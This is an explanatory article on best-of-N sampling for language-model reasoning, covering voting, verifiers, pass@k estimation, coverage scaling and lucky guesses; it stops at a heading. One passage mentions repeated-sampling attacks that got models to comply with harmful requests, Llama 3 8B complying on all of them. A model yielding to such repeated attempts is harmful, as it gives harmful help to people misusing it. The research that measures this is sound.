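# Best-of-N sampling as a baseline for reasoning, and the correct solutions it misses

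## What best-of-N sampling is and the two ways it fails

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. It samples N complete attempts at the same question and returns one of them by a fixed rule. Researchers use it mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, programming tasks, logic puzzles and formal proofs. It is also the usual baseline for more elaborate ways of using computation for reasoning. If a model that criticises and rewrites its own work four times does no better than the same model making five fresh attempts, the criticism has no benefit beyond that of the extra attempts.

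### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities. For a token i with score z_i, the probability is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

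where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a number that the user can normally set. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary again for the longer text. On a reasoning problem most of this text is working, with the answer at the end, which is why people call the whole attempt a reasoning chain. It is also what "sample" means here: one complete attempt, which the model writes without seeing its other attempts.

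A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support system has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
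| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every row, but the system looks up the order nearly nine times in ten at 0.5 and less than half the time at 2.0.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the top-scoring token every time (greedy decoding). In principle this gives the same chain on every call, which is useless for best-of-N. Hosted models still vary a little at temperature zero, however. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. This incidental variation is no substitute for sampling. Even above temperature zero, N calls that reuse one random seed under identical conditions can return the same sample N times, because sampling software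 draws from a pseudo-random sequence.

One different token matters because every later token depends on it. If a chain begins with "let" instead of "try", the model may set up an equation instead of testing small numbers. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows nearly 10^94 different continuations of just twenty tokens. Two long chains sampled at an ordinary temperature will therefore rarely match word for word, but they often reach the same final answer, and that answer is sometimes wrong.

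Best-of-N sampling ordinarily uses temperatures between roughly 0.5 and 1. The exact value matters less to average accuracy than one might expect. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 samples per question from small Qwen3 models at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of correct samples stayed nearly the same throughout, although temperature did make a difference on individual hard questions. Not every hosted model lets the user choose the temperature. An error message in the developer-forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that a setting of 0.1 was rejected and that 1 was the only permitted value.

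### The procedure

1. Draw N samples from the same model, with the same prompt and settings.
2. Extract the final answer from each.
3. Apply a selection rule that picks one answer without knowing which is right.

Extracting the final answer from a sample can introduce errors. A typical parser for arithmetic takes the first number after the words "The answer is", so it returns nothing, or the wrong thing, when a chain ends any other way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran eight models on multiple-choice tests and found that one of them appeared to give 20 distinct answers on a test with four options. After Althoubi excluded the responses that the grader could not match to an option, there were exactly four. Errors of this kind carry over into vote counts and measures of how much samples disagree. Programs and formal proofs don't need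 this parsing because they can be checked directly. When the task is to repair a software repository, one sample may be a whole session in which the model opens files, runs tools and edits code.

The simplest selection rule is majority vote, also called self-consistency, which returns the most frequent answer even if it has less than half the votes. The alternative is a verifier, which is anything that scores or accepts samples, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a reward model trained to grade attempts, or a language model acting as judge.

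Here, "best-of-N" includes voting, but some papers use the term more narrowly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for selection by a score and puts voting in a separate family. Other papers do the same, so a results table may have separate rows for "majority vote" and "best-of-N" even though both use the same samples.

### Where the method came from

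Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI established the scored version of best-of-N sampling in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 school mathematics problems, now known as GSM8K, and trained GPT-3 models on them. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one that a separately trained verifier rated most likely to be correct. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from a model thirty times the size. Part of their motivation was that a solution rarely recovered after a mistake, so starting again was more useful than continuing. (Models trained to reason at length now do some checking and backtracking within a single chain.) They used a temperature of zero when sampling one solution and 0.7 when sampling 100.

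Five months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) did without a verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, they sampled 40 chains per question and chose the most common final answer. With PaLM-540B, a 540-billion-parameter language model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%, but accuracy on a test of commonsense questions rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. The method relies on their hypothesis that correct chains, even when they reason differently, agree on the final answer more than wrong chains do.

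*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested values of N as high as 10,000. It measured coverage, also written pass@N, which is the share of problems that at least one sample solves. It separately examined how often a selection rule can find a correct sample.

### Why it became the baseline

Voting needs no training, labelled data or second model, so anyone who can query a model can use it. A comparison that uses a trained reward model should account for the training that model required. Samples can also be generated in parallel. With enough hardware, a hundred samples take little longer than the slowest of them, whereas a model that revises its answer must finish each draft before starting the next. Brown and colleagues point out that sampling many answers to one prompt also uses hardware efficiently, because the server can process large batches and reuse computation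 for the text that all the samples share. Total compute still grows roughly in proportion to N.

For judging other methods, the most useful property of best-of-N is that it changes only the number of attempts and keeps the model and prompt the same, so it measures how much extra computation helps by itself. If a new method uses twenty times the tokens of a single attempt, it has to beat twenty attempts with a sensible selection rule, because beating a single attempt shows very little.

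### A missing solution or a missed one

Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of three problems, and a majority vote picks the answer. The numbers are invented.

| Problem | Right answer | Answers in the five samples | Vote returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12, 9, 12, 12, 15 | 12 | Solved |
| B | 40 | 36, 40, 36, 36, 40 | 36 | Selection failure: the right answer was there and lost 3–2 |
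| C | 7 | 5, 9, 14, 9, 3 | 9 | Absent solution: no sample was correct |

Coverage is two problems out of three, but the vote solves only one. A perfect checker would also solve problem B. On problem C it could only reject all five samples, which is still better than returning 9. Voting does no better here than a single attempt. Since 5 of the 15 samples are correct, one random sample per problem would also score a third on average. The vote raised the chance of success on problem A from 60% to 100%, but lowered it on problem B from 40% to zero.

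Drawing more samples does not fix both failures. If, in the long run, the model answers problem B with 36 six times in ten and 40 four times in ten, a vote over 500 samples is more likely to be wrong than a vote over five. Problem B needs a better selection rule, while problem C needs a correct sample, which could come from more attempts, more varied attempts or a better model. Without an answer key or a trustworthy verifier, the person running the vote can't easily tell the two cases apart, because in both a wrong answer gets the most votes.

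"Absent" always means absent from these N samples. The success rate p, the chance that a single sample solves the problem, may be zero or just small. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes true blind spots from ordinary misses, and warns that even a flat curve of coverage against N does not measure the blind spots directly. Wu and colleagues give an example from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Counting the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π essentially requires reducing the equation to sin(5x) = k/7 for whole numbers k. At temperature 0.7, their model did this in 2 of 1,024 samples. At that rate, 50 samples have about a one in eleven chance of including a correct one. At temperature 0.9, none of the samples found the reduction, and the model typically guessed from a list of approximate crossing points.

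The same experiments show that a sample can contain the right answer without a valid solution. When Wu and colleagues went from 1,024 to 13,312 samples on that competition, the model seemed to solve a few more problems. They then had GPT-5 check the reasoning and found that the model had guessed the right numbers. On problems with short numerical answers, a very large N can therefore make it look as if selection failed when no sample contained a valid solution.

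### What shared mistakes do

Error homogeneity is the tendency of a model's wrong samples to make the same mistake or give the same wrong answer. It caused the vote on problem B to fail. If the three wrong samples had answered 36, 31 and 44, the two correct ones would have won the vote with no change in the success rate. According to Althoubi, a vote can discard wrong answers that are spread out, but it selects a wrong answer when the errors concentrate on it.

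A shared mistake can also leave no correct sample. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describe a model that sets up the right equations for a word problem and then makes the same arithmetic error in attempt after attempt. If nearly every attempt contains the error, p is close to zero, and all five samples are likely to be wrong in the same way. Further sampling averages out random variation but does not remove the shared error. Cai and colleagues propose running the calculation as code, which prevents this error but not a misreading of the problem.

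A correct solution can also be missing when the samples differ from one another. The wrong answers to problem C are mostly different, as one would expect when a problem is too hard and each attempt goes wrong at a different point. For a given p, the pattern of wrong answers affects only selection, not whether a correct answer appears among the samples. Low agreement is therefore a reason to distrust the winning answer, but it isn't evidence that the samples include a correct one.

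### Which failure is more common

How often each failure occurs depends heavily on the task, the model and N. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) compares coverage with voting on records of repeated sampling. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, with up to 10,000 samples per problem, coverage reaches 100% and voting accuracy levels off at 87%, so every remaining error is a selection failure. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on harder mathematics, with 256 samples per problem, coverage is 88% and voting accuracy is 45%. The samples contain no correct answer for 12% of the problems, and for another 43% they contain one that voting doesn't select.

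The balance is reversed in *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), where a model translates logic puzzles from a law-school admission test into formal statements and a filter discards bad translations before the vote. With 20 samples per puzzle, GPT-4 got 51 puzzles wrong. In 35 of those, no correct candidate reached the vote, and in the other 16, one did but lost. GPT-4o made 50 errors, 37 of the first kind and 13 of the second. The filter may have discarded correct candidates in some of the 35 and 37 cases, and those would strictly be selection failures too.

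Correct samples are often rare even when they exist, and then any rule that favors agreement among samples will miss them. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tests models on finding the point in a screenshot that an instruction refers to. Among the items that a perfect selector could correct by choosing from eight samples, the right location often appeared only once or twice. Choosing the most central of the eight points, a rough counterpart to voting, changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points.

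Reducing one failure can also make the other worse. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) tries to predict a particular person's position on an issue. One method has Gemini Flash list varied candidates, each with a probability. The correct stance was among them for 73.2% of targets, but the method selected it in only 34.8% of those cases. A consensus method had the correct stance available for only 33.8% of targets, but selected it in 81% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives an overall accuracy of about 25% for the first method and about 27% for the consensus method.

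## Drawing the samples and measuring coverage

How many samples a problem needs depends on its success rate p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The coverage of one problem is the probability that at least one sample solves it. If each sample independently has probability p of being correct, a hundred samples give a coverage of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, when p = 0.01, but only about 1% when p = 0.0001.

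| Success rate p | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 29,956 |

The last column comes from setting the formula equal to 0.95, which gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p this is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Drawing 1/p samples is not enough to reach 95%, because if a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, more than a third of sets of a thousand attempts will contain no solution.

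The formula requires attempts at a given problem to be independent. Ordinary sampling meets this requirement if each call uses fresh randomness and the model never sees its earlier attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* tests for independence using records of five separate sessions, each with 256 samples per problem. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by hardly more than chance would produce (the estimated correlation was 0.0007).

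The success rate depends on the prompt, temperature, tools, token limit and grader as well as the model. An attempt that hits the token limit or returns no readable answer counts as a failure. Discarding such attempts and drawing replacements adds attempts that aren't counted.

### A limit on every selection rule

A selection rule returns one of the N samples, so it can only return a correct one if the model has produced one. The chance of returning a correct sample is therefore no greater than the chance of drawing one. The chance that at least one of several events happens is in turn no greater than the sum of their separate chances, and each sample is correct with probability p. Together:

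P(the returned sample is correct) ≤ P(at least one sample is correct) ≤ Np

The proof does not assume independence, so the limit holds even when the samples' errors are correlated. It applies to a majority vote, a reward model or an expert with the answer key. With p = 0.0001 and N = 100, no selection rule succeeds more than 1% of the time, and a better verifier cannot raise that limit. Once N reaches 1/p, the limit Np is 100% and no longer rules anything out. A method that reads the samples and writes a new answer can exceed the limit, because its answer may not appear in any of them.

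### What a run of failures shows

If p were 3/N, all N samples would fail with probability about e^−3, or 5%, and a larger p would make this less likely. So if all N samples fail, p is probably below 3/N, which is 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% confidence limit, so it will sometimes be wrong when applied to many problems. Among a hundred problems with p exactly equal to 3/N, about five will show no success.

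No number of failures proves that p is zero, and a difference between zero and a small count may be due to chance. On the AIME problem about counting zeros, the model that Wu and colleagues tested found the key step twice at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. If the true rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 samples would contain no success about 14% of the time, so the two counts alone are weak evidence that the higher temperature made the solution rarer.

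### Estimating coverage from a larger pool

The obvious way to measure coverage at k attempts is to draw k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success. This is noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the method that most later work uses. They were testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short Python problems with unit tests. For each problem they drew n samples, with n larger than k, counted the c correct ones and calculated

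1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With 20 samples, 2 of them correct, there are 15,504 ways to choose five. Of these groups, 8,568 miss both correct samples, so the estimate of coverage at five attempts is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 0.45. The final score is the average of these estimates over the problems.

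The estimate is unbiased because any k of the n samples are a fair run of k attempts, and the formula averages over all such runs. Putting the observed success rate directly into the coverage formula gives a different number, 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41. This shortcut underestimates coverage on average because (1 − p)^k is convex (it curves upwards), so random errors in the estimate of p raise the calculated chance of failure more than they lower it.

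The binomial coefficients become enormous for large n, so Chen and colleagues instead compute the estimate as 1 minus the product of (1 − k/i) for every i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example this is 1 − (14/19)(15/20), again 0.45. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group of k contains a correct one and the estimate is 1.

The formula cannot estimate coverage for more attempts than the n samples drawn, and at k = n its estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples to report values of k up to 100. They found that the best temperature depends on k. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since a varied set of samples is more likely to include a success. A baseline run at the best temperature for one attempt may therefore underperform at large N.

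Some uses of the estimator break its assumptions. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of test cases for one program as n, which should be the number of attempts at writing the program. Applying the estimator to PlanSearch, which produces many programs in a single run from ideas written in plain language, is a milder problem. These programs are not independent, so the formula gives the chance that k picks from that run include a success. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) acknowledges the possible bias and treats it as small in practice.

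### From one problem to a benchmark

Coverage on a benchmark is the average of the formula's results for each problem. It can't be calculated from the average success rate alone, because benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. Suppose a model has p = 0.5 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. With N = 8, it solves nearly every problem in the first half and none in the second, so coverage is about 50%. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 0.25 would give 90%.

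*When More Sampling Hurts* proves that, for two or more attempts, the averaged formula overstates coverage whenever success rates differ between problems. Convexity also causes this error, although it makes the shortcut for a single problem understate coverage.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, 27% of the time on average. With ten attempts per problem, the measured success rates of the individual problems give 61% coverage, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. If all the problems were equally hard, coverage would be 96%.

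The same spread in difficulty limits how much extra samples improve an estimate of a model's average accuracy. *When More Sampling Hurts* calculates an effective number of samples, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem. On four sets of records with 10,000 samples per problem, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so those 10,000 samples were only about as informative as two independent ones for estimating average accuracy on problems of that kind. More samples make the result for the chosen problems more precise, but a more representative result requires more problems. With 128 problems and coverage near 50%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of problems is about nine percentage points, even if the coverage of every problem is known exactly.

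### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues produced those records in 2024. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on four benchmarks: 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 130 theorems to prove in the formal language Lean, and 140 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks. They also used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with an open-source agent framework to make 250 attempts per issue on a fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real issues to fix in software repositories.

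One attempt per issue fixed 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, while 250 attempts per issue fixed 56% at least once. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. This comparison favours repeated sampling, because the benchmark's tests identified the successful attempts. A developer with a new bug would not normally have those tests and would need another way to choose among 250 patches.

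Small models gained the most in relative terms. On CodeContests, Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but the additional samples barely improved the results of majority voting.

Several attempts with a cheaper model could also beat one attempt with a more expensive model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite issues for a total of $10.80 at 2024 prices. A single attempt per issue fixed 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With equal computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean theorems. On CodeContests, the larger model was nearly always the better choice.

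Sampling many attempts also exposes faults in the grading. Brown and colleagues found 34 SWE-bench Lite issues where the same patch could pass the tests on one run and fail them on another. A wrong patch can pass such tests by luck, and this is more likely to happen at least once in 250 attempts. They therefore ran these tests eleven times and took the majority result.

Other errors hide correct solutions and can produce a measured success rate of zero. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems with Python reference solutions, the tests rejected at least some solutions that the dataset itself listed as correct. On GSM8K, there was only one problem where all 10,000 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's attempts were marked wrong, a question about average losses on horse races. The answer key listed $3, but the correct answer was $3.50.

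### Why coverage grows slowly

If a model has any chance of solving a given problem in one sample, each additional sample shrinks the chance of having no solution by the same factor. Coverage of a whole benchmark usually rises much more slowly. Brown and colleagues fitted many of their coverage curves with exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of samples and a and b are constants for each model and benchmark. In many cases, every tenfold increase in samples raised coverage by roughly the same number of percentage points.

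The table at the start of this section shows why. A hundred samples almost certainly solve a problem with p = 0.1, probably solve one with p = 0.01 and rarely solve one with p = 0.001. With a thousand samples, roughly the same results hold for values of p ten times smaller. If a benchmark has about as many problems with p between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1, each tenfold increase in N brings about as many more problems within reach.

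Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved this as a theorem in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. After N attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success rate per attempt, p, below about 1/N, so the coverage curve depends on how many problems have very small success rates. If the density of success rates near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then the negative logarithm of coverage falls in proportion to N^(−b) for large N. When coverage is high, this quantity is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the curve implies a power law in the success rates.

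If a benchmark's success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over that range, which is 1/(N + 1). Halving it takes about twice as many attempts. With b = 0.3, more problems have tiny success rates, and halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia models solving 128 MATH problems and on records of repeated attempts to make models comply with harmful requests, where compliance counts as success. On individual problems and requests, failure rates fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, while the averages generally followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its average success rate rose faster than a power law allows, because every harmful request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no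 group of requests that succeeded only very rarely.

This suggests forecasting coverage from fewer samples by fitting a distribution to the success rates and calculating the rest of the curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this cut the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve. Iyengar's forecasting method, which also models the spread of difficulty, beat curve fitting in some settings with imperfect verifiers but not for coverage alone. But the forecast depends on problems with no successes so far, and the samples contain almost no information about how those problems' success rates are distributed.

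If 20% of the problems in a benchmark have p = 0, coverage approaches 80% as k grows. A fitted exp(a·k^b) that rises with k and has a negative b always approaches 100%, so extrapolating it assumes that no problem has p = 0. All eight Pythia models had zero coverage on CodeContests after 10,000 attempts per problem. Each model failed 1.4 million times, so by the rule of three its average success rate was probably below about two in a million. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

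### Right answers without solutions

The lucky guesses that Wu and colleagues found on the AIME are easy to make when a grader checks only the final answer, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random from that range would have 64% coverage after 1,024 attempts and almost 100% after 13,312.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) built a better guesser for MATH, which ignores the question and lists answers from the benchmark's training set, from most to least common. They tested it on the same 128 problems as Brown and colleagues. With 1,000 guesses it covered 73% of them, more than any Pythia model did with 1,000 samples. Brown and colleagues had reported that Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The guesser covered more problems with a tenth as many attempts, so this rise need not reflect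 a large hidden ability.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct did better than guessing, with 97% coverage after 1,000 samples. But ten of its samples followed by 990 guesses from the list already reached 91%. Yona and colleagues propose reporting the share of the remaining gap that a model closes:

(model coverage − guessing coverage) / (1 − guessing coverage)

For 1,000 Llama samples, this is (0.97 − 0.73) / 0.27, or 89%. For the mixture, it is 67%. The guesser has one advantage over the model because it never repeats an answer, so its 1,000 tries are all different.

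The two studies also differed in how often correct answers came from valid reasoning. Yona and colleagues read ten chains from Pythia-12B that ended in the right answer and found that nine had faulty reasoning. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model wrote 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to be the correct distance. Brown and colleagues checked 105 chains with accepted answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and judged over 90% of them valid. The proportion of successes that are lucky guesses therefore varies, and these guesses matter most when valid solutions are rare, the possible answers are few and N is large.

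For a benchmark with short answers, it is therefore worth running a guesser with the same number of attempts and reading some of the reasoning chains behind the rarest successes. Programs and formal proofs are much harder to guess, although an incorrect program can still pass a weak set of tests.

### FrontierMath, one year apart

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing rarely works. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 of the problems, with a token limit ten times the usual one (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 2025). A single run scored 29%, compared with 25% under the usual limit, when GPT-5 had run out of tokens on 3% of the problems.

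Coverage rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32. The second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI guessed that the curve would level off below 50%. It then drew ten of the unsolved problems at random and tried each 100 more times, with no successes. These failures suggest a success rate below about 3% for any one of the problems and an average below 0.3% across all ten.

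Sampling can still miss rare solutions. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Its success rate is 1 in 1,024, and it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. A hundred attempts would all fail about nine times in ten.

Adding the available runs of other models raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57%. Epoch AI estimated that this share would stay below 70% even with further runs of all the models. Most models solved the same problems. The largest exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model had solved and was the only one with web search.

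Errors in the benchmark accounted for some of the apparent ceiling. The 2025 estimate allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In 2025, a correct answer to a problem with a wrong answer key would have counted as a failure, and drawing more samples could not have fixed that.

Better models also solved problems on which earlier ones had repeatedly failed. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, before the revision, ten runs of GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting solved 38% of Tier 4, a separate set of harder FrontierMath problems, at least once. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the new model. The revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Even if GPT-5.4 had failed on all 19, about eleven of its roughly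 thirty failures would have been on unchanged problems, and GPT-6 Astra must have solved nearly all of those. One model's failure to solve a problem in any of its samples therefore doesn't show that the problem is beyond language models.

### When coverage curves cross

A model that does better with one attempt can do worse with many. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* gives an invented example in which one model solves three problems with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another solves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. With a single attempt, the first model has 53% coverage and the second has 13%. The second overtakes the first at eleven attempts, and at a hundred it has nearly 100% coverage while the first has 70%. The first model falls behind because it hardly ever solves the first problem, although it is much more reliable on the other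 two.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that reach a correct answer, has this effect on reasoning models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models had higher coverage with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. They concluded that the training mostly made the model better at finding solutions the base model could already reach.

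One objection is that lucky guesses can inflate a base model's coverage at large N. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and by that measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems. Crossing curves also don't prove that training has removed a solution. In the invented example, the first model's success rate on the third problem is 0.001, so about 3,000 attempts would give it a 95% chance of solving that problem too.

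## Choosing one answer from the samples

A system has to return one answer, and the methods for choosing it differ mainly in what they need besides the samples. A majority vote needs only answers that a program can compare. A reward model needs training on graded examples, a language model acting as judge needs extra calls, and an exact checker needs a task with a formal test of success.

### Majority vote

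A program extracts the final answer from each sample, groups answers that mean the same thing (1/2 and 0.5, for example), and returns the answer from the largest group. This takes almost no extra computation once the samples exist. The method doesn't work directly on essays, proofs or programs, because two correct ones rarely match.

If one answer is more probable than every other, its chance of winning the vote approaches 1 as N grows, because the share of samples that give each answer approaches that answer's probability by the law of large numbers. *When More Sampling Hurts* concludes that the vote's accuracy on a single problem rises toward 100% if the most probable answer is right and falls toward zero if it is wrong. Even when it is wrong, coverage still rises toward 100% as long as p is above zero.

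Take two invented problems with p = 0.3. On problem D, the wrong answers spread over seven values with a probability of 10% each. On problem E, one wrong answer has a probability of 45% and five others have 5% each. Coverage is the same for both, and with 16 samples it is already 1 − 0.7^16, or 99.7%. The vote behaves very differently (ties are broken at random):

| | 1 sample | 16 samples | 100 samples |
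|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, both problems | 30% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Vote is right on problem D | 30% | 69% | over 99% |
| Vote is right on problem E | 30% | 24% | 4% |

On problem E, a single sample works better than a vote over a hundred. The correct answer to problem D wins with 30% of the votes because no wrong answer gets nearly as many.

The 1-billion-parameter Llama model shows both effects on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where its vote scored 45% against a coverage of 88%. The model gave the right answer in more than half of its samples on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes were therefore like problem D, where the right answer was the most common but didn't have a majority. But according to *When More Sampling Hurts*, the vote had levelled off by about 64 of the 256 samples, so a larger N would not have corrected the vote on most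 of the problems where a right answer was sampled but not chosen.

A vote can take much longer to settle when two answers are nearly tied. If the right answer has a probability of 31% and the most common wrong answer has 29%, the right answer takes about 4,000 samples to lead 95% of the time. This is because its expected lead grows in proportion to N, while random variation grows in proportion to √N. A benchmark usually contains some problems where the vote settles quickly on the right answer and others where it drifts slowly towards a wrong one. Voting accuracy on the benchmark can therefore rise over the first few samples and decline later.

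### When a verifier accepts wrong samples

A verifier can rescue a correct sample that would lose a vote, but only if it rejects enough of the wrong ones. Suppose it accepts correct samples at a rate τ and wrong samples at a rate f. A random sample is both correct and accepted with probability τp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted samples that are correct is therefore

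τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

This formula does not depend on N. With p = 0.01, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the share of accepted samples that are correct is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%. The verifier accepts only one wrong sample in twenty, but wrong samples are 99 times as common as correct ones, so it accepts more than five wrong samples for every correct one.

Iyengar derives the exact success rate of a rule that returns a random accepted sample and fails if there is none. It is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts a given sample. For the same example:

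| Samples | Coverage | Chance of returning a correct sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 15% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15% |

Drawing more than about fifty samples adds almost nothing. The verifier's false-acceptance rate would have to be below about 0.9% for even half of the accepted samples to be correct.

The same verifier has much higher precision on easier problems. Of the samples it accepts, 89% are correct at p = 0.3 and 67% at p = 0.1, but less than 2% at p = 0.001. Precision on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to precision on hard ones. Pooling problems can also inflate the measured accuracy of a verifier that outputs scores. Iyengar measured how often a correct sample outscored a wrong one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The correct sample scored higher 79% of the time when the two samples could come from different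 tasks and 75% when they came from the same task. The verifier tended to give higher scores on easy tasks, which raises the pooled figure but does not help it choose among attempts at one task.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how false acceptances increase with the number of attempts. They were collecting solutions to train mathematical models on, and grouped problems by how many attempts it took before an automatic verifier accepted one. Human experts then re-marked a random selection of the accepted solutions:

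| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that experts judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

Two language models that re-marked the solutions found far fewer errors than the experts did (24% and 13% in the last group), so a model is a poor substitute for experts in this kind of audit. The groups also differ in difficulty. Problems that take more attempts tend to have a lower p, and the formula then predicts that a smaller share of the accepted solutions will be correct, even if the verifier is equally accurate. An acceptance after a long run of rejections therefore deserves more suspicion than an immediate one.

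### A trained reward model

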